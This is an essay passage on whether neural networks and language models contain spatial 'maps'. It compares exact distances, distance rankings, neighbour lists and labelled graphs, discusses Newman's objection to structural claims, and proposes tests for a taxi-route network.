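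Peer and colleagues think that people have both maps and graphs and rely on one or the other depending on the place and the task. One brain-imaging study they discuss found activity related to straight-line distance in the front of the hippocampus and to path distance in the back. Having both also seems the most plausible explanation of the behaviour. Experiments on shortcuts alone may never distinguish maps from graphs, because a labelled graph can become very precise with practice. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* notes that pointing from one place to another can then be as accurate as with a Euclidean map.

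Researchers who study networks have the advantage of being able to inspect the activation vectors directly, but they can't copy the psychologists' test of consistency. Straight-line distances between vectors are always the same in both directions and always obey the triangle inequality, even in an untrained network. An inconsistent labelled graph would therefore show up only in what the network computes or outputs, for example if the network gave one distance from Lyon to Turin and another from Turin to Lyon.

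### The case for connections

People call the diagram of the London Underground a map, although it severely distorts distances and directions. It keeps the order of stations along each line and the places where lines meet, which is enough to plan a journey nobody has made before. If the diagram is a map, then a map doesn't have to preserve exact distances or their ranking. Peer and colleagues add that people usually know how landmarks connect even when their sense of distance is badly distorted. On the topological view, a layout that keeps these connections is a map.

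The wormhole experiment counts against a plain record of links as well as against an accurate map, though it is often taken to support this view. People took shorter routes, and their shortcuts had consistent directions. The route test couldn't show whether people were minimising metres or the number of junctions, but Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that could. *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014) found that people chose the route with the fewest metres over longer ones with the same number of links. A defender of the topological view can accommodate these results by adding lengths and angles to the links. The result is a labelled graph, which keeps distances locally but not across the whole layout.

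The view is also difficult to apply to networks because the usual test checks nearest neighbours rather than connections. Two stations on different lines can be 200 metres apart on the street but far apart by train, so an accurate copy of the Underground diagram could fail a neighbour test based on street distance. A researcher who wants to claim that a network has this kind of map should measure the target distance in stops.

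### The case for rankings

The ordinal view has no well-known defender in the debate about animals, but the mathematics suggests an argument for it. If places are dense and both layouts have the same number of dimensions, the ranking of distances nearly fixes the whole layout, so anyone who has the ranking can work out the distances up to scale. If a map is whatever lets a user work out the distances, then a layout with the right ranking is a map.

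It also weakens the strict view's fourth premise, because a ranking can produce good shortcuts without any numbers or angles. Suppose places lie 100 metres apart in a square grid on open ground, and a walker wants to reach one 1,000 metres east and 300 metres north. At every step, the walker goes to whichever of the eight surrounding places ranks nearest to the goal. This takes three diagonal steps and seven straight ones, or 1,124 metres, compared with 1,044 in a straight line. On a grid like this, the rule never adds more than about 8% to the straight-line distance. The walker must know how to reach the surrounding places, but doesn't need to know the direction of the goal.

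A list of neighbours is less useful. The walker can look for the route with the fewest steps, but many routes have ten steps, the longest of them 1,373 metres, and the list gives no basis for choosing among them.

The best objection to the ordinal view is that a ranking of distances doesn't show which of two routes is shorter when each has several legs. A route with legs of 1 and 9 kilometres is longer than one with legs of 4 and 5. But if a network replaces every distance with its square root, the ranking stays the same and the totals become 4 and about 4.24, so the longer route looks shorter. A ranking also doesn't show which towns a traveller with fuel for 20 kilometres can reach.

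Dense sampling removes this freedom for a researcher who rebuilds the layout from the ranking in the right number of dimensions. It doesn't help a network that only compares activation distances, unless the network also rebuilds the layout. The ranking is still enough for such a network on tasks that only require comparing single distances, such as the planner's task in the two-room arena.

### The case for use

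The functional view focuses instead on how the system uses the resemblance. In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer described structural representation as a basis for surrogative reasoning, in which someone reasons about one thing by working with another that shares its structure. For example, an engineer can test a model bridge and draw conclusions about the real one. Maps are the standard example, and Artiga (2024), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, describes the analogy with maps as a key motivation for the idea of structural representation.

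Nicholas Shea added a condition in 2018 to exclude accidental resemblances. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relation among its internal states, and the matching relation in the world must matter for what the system does. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Resemblances in structure are common, and most of them explain nothing.
2. A resemblance helps to explain a system's success only if the system's processing depends on it.
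3. To call something a map is to say that its resemblance to a place helps to explain successful behaviour.

A layout is therefore a map only at the level that the system uses. A passenger who carries an accurate street plan but only counts stations is using the plan as a graph. Likewise, if a network's activations contained exact distances but its later layers only detected which places were adjacent, the network would not be using exact distances.

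An unread map in a drawer is still a map, but people made it to be read, and there are conventions for reading it. Activation vectors have no such conventions, so their only possible users are the rest of the network and the researcher. If only the researcher can use the layout, it seems more accurate to say that the researcher can draw a map from the network than that the network has one.

Warren raises another objection, from the psychologist James Gibson, who asked who inside the head looks at the map. An inner observer would need its own inner map, and so on without end. Networks show that this regress can be avoided, because a later layer multiplies the activation vector by its weights and gets a result that depends on where the vector lies, without an observer.

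The functional view adds a requirement to the other three without replacing them, so a researcher still has to say which level the network uses.

### Newman's objection

The first premise of the functional argument, that resemblances in structure are common, has a famous and extreme version. In 1927 Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, not its intrinsic qualities. The mathematician Max Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that such knowledge would be almost empty. He says that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, we could draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of people who know each other. Newman calls the drawing a map of the group.

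He objects that for any structure we choose, any collection with the right number of members has some relation among its members with that structure. So if we say only that a relation with a certain structure exists, we have said only how many things there are.

The same trick works on a neural network. We can label any four activation vectors A, B, C and D, even if they come from an untrained network, and define the "network distance" between two vectors as the road distance between the towns with the same labels. By this definition, the network preserves every distance exactly.

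The new distance looks like cheating because it is just a list of the answers. Newman considered excluding relations of this kind, which he called fictitious, but found that excluding them wasn't enough. His example has four objects named a, α, β and γ, and requires a relation that links a to each of the others and holds between no other pair. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it is real, though trivial. Russell couldn't insist on important relations either, since he held that we know nothing about the relations in the unperceived world except which things they connect.

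Place names give language models a relation much like Newman's alphabets. Garg's baseline showed that the spelling of a name reveals a good deal about where a place is. A relation based on spelling therefore isn't fictitious, but it isn't what people mean by a map in a language model.

### Natural relations and used relations

One reply to Newman restricts which relations count. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* defends Russell by taking relations "in intension", identified by what they are rather than by the pairs they hold between. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. Claiming only that some relations or other have the right structure amounts to a claim about the number of objects, but describing the structure of particular relations is far from trivial.

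Studies of networks make the second kind of claim as long as they choose the distance measure in advance. The formula for straight-line distance doesn't involve kilometres and applies to every pair of vectors. Most layouts would not match a road by this measure, so a match is informative.

Newman's objection applies a little more with each choice the researcher makes afterwards. A linear probe that can fit any arrangement of its training places comes close to the triviality he described. The best protection is to test the probe on held-out places. A list of answers covers only the pairs on it, so a rule that works for new places must be more than a list. The rule could still depend on something like spelling, so the researcher also needs baselines for the obvious trivial relations.

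A still stricter standard counts only relations the network uses. Newman thought that nobody could rank the relations of an unperceived world by importance, but a network's relations can be tested by experiment. A researcher can change the distance between two vectors and see whether the output changes as predicted. This might single out a distance other than the straight-line one, because a layer that multiplies the vectors by a matrix W responds to the length of W(u − v) rather than u − v. The test doesn't show that the distance the network uses matches distance on the ground, since it might instead reflect how often texts mention two places together.

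### Ties to the world

Even when a relation is natural and the network uses it, the relation does not determine what the layout is a map of. Positions of 0, 1, 3 and 7 fit four towns on a road and events in 2000, 2001, 2003 and 2007 equally well. Symmetry adds to the ambiguity. Twelve evenly spaced points on a ring can be matched with the months in 24 ways without changing any distance, because January can go at any of the 12 points and the months can run in either direction.

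The remedy is to tie some items to the world independently of the structure, which a researcher can do with anchors whose coordinates are known. The network also has its own tie, because it computes the vector for Paris from the name "Paris". Shuffling the names tests how much of the match depends on these ties. If the shuffled names fit as well as the real ones, the layout has the right shape, but its points don't correspond to the right places.

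The people who wrote a language model's training text used the word "Paris" for the city, and many of them had been there. A person who has only read about Paris depends on the same kind of link to the city, and we don't usually say that this person's idea of where Paris lies is about a word. This counts against the objection that a language model's tie is only to the word.

Newman similarly concluded that Russell needed at least one directly known relation, such as nearness in space and time, for knowledge of structure to be very informative. This is a reason to reject claims that a network contains a map when the only evidence is that its activations have the right shape.

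### Which questions each level can answer

The level determines what a user could learn from the layout. The table applies if the layout is correct at the stated level and the user knows which place each point represents.

| Question | Exact distances | Ranking of distances | Neighbour lists | Labelled graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far is it from A to B? | Yes, once the scale is known | Only within limits, which narrow as places become denser | No, only the number of links | Roughly, by adding up a route |
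| Is A nearer to B or to C? | Yes | Yes | Only if just one of them is on A's list | Roughly |
| What is next to A? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if "next to" means linked by a path |
| Which way is a shortcut from A to B? | Yes, once the orientation is known and mirror images are ruled out | Roughly, by moving to the neighbour nearest B | A route with few links, which may not be short | Roughly, with errors that grow along the route |
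| Is there a way through from A to B? | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row is an exception to the usual hierarchy. Exact distances give the most information about position, but they don't show where the walls are. A graph of paths does, so someone navigating a building might reasonably prefer it to a perfect scale model of the rooms' positions.

Ranking distances correctly seems the most sensible minimum for calling a network's geometry a "map". The atlas would not qualify if exact distances were required. Connections alone are too weak a standard, because they would admit Newman's drawing of who knows whom, and someone who hears that a language model contains a map of Europe will expect it to show which of two cities is nearer to a third. A layout that gets only the connections right can be called a "graph". A claim about a map should also state its scale, because a network can rank distances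 between countries well but distances between neighbouring towns badly.

### The Manhattan network again

The network trained on taxi routes is a good test of these distinctions because the evidence that it contains a map is mixed. A researcher can use the positions that the linear probe recovers to answer every question in the table except the last. But distances between the network's activations depend much more on legal moves than on location, so they would be a poor guide even to which of two intersections is nearer.

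The information the network has been shown to use looks more like part of a labelled graph. Its legal moves show that it has learned which streets connect, and the goal compass supplies a direction to the destination. Nobody has shown that it uses distances or distance rankings.

The network could still have a map if it computes the compass's direction from a consistent set of positions. The return shortcuts in the wormhole maze suggest a test. A researcher could read the compass at intersection A with B as the destination, and at B with A as the destination. If both intersections have fixed positions in one layout, the two directions should be exactly opposite.

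A stricter version would use all the directions together. There are over 20 million compass directions, one for each ordered pair of intersections, but a flat layout has only two coordinates per intersection to fit them with. If one layout fits nearly all the directions, including those for pairs not used to fit it, the network behaves as if it had a map. "Graph" is the better word if the directions conflict and the taxi still reaches its destination.
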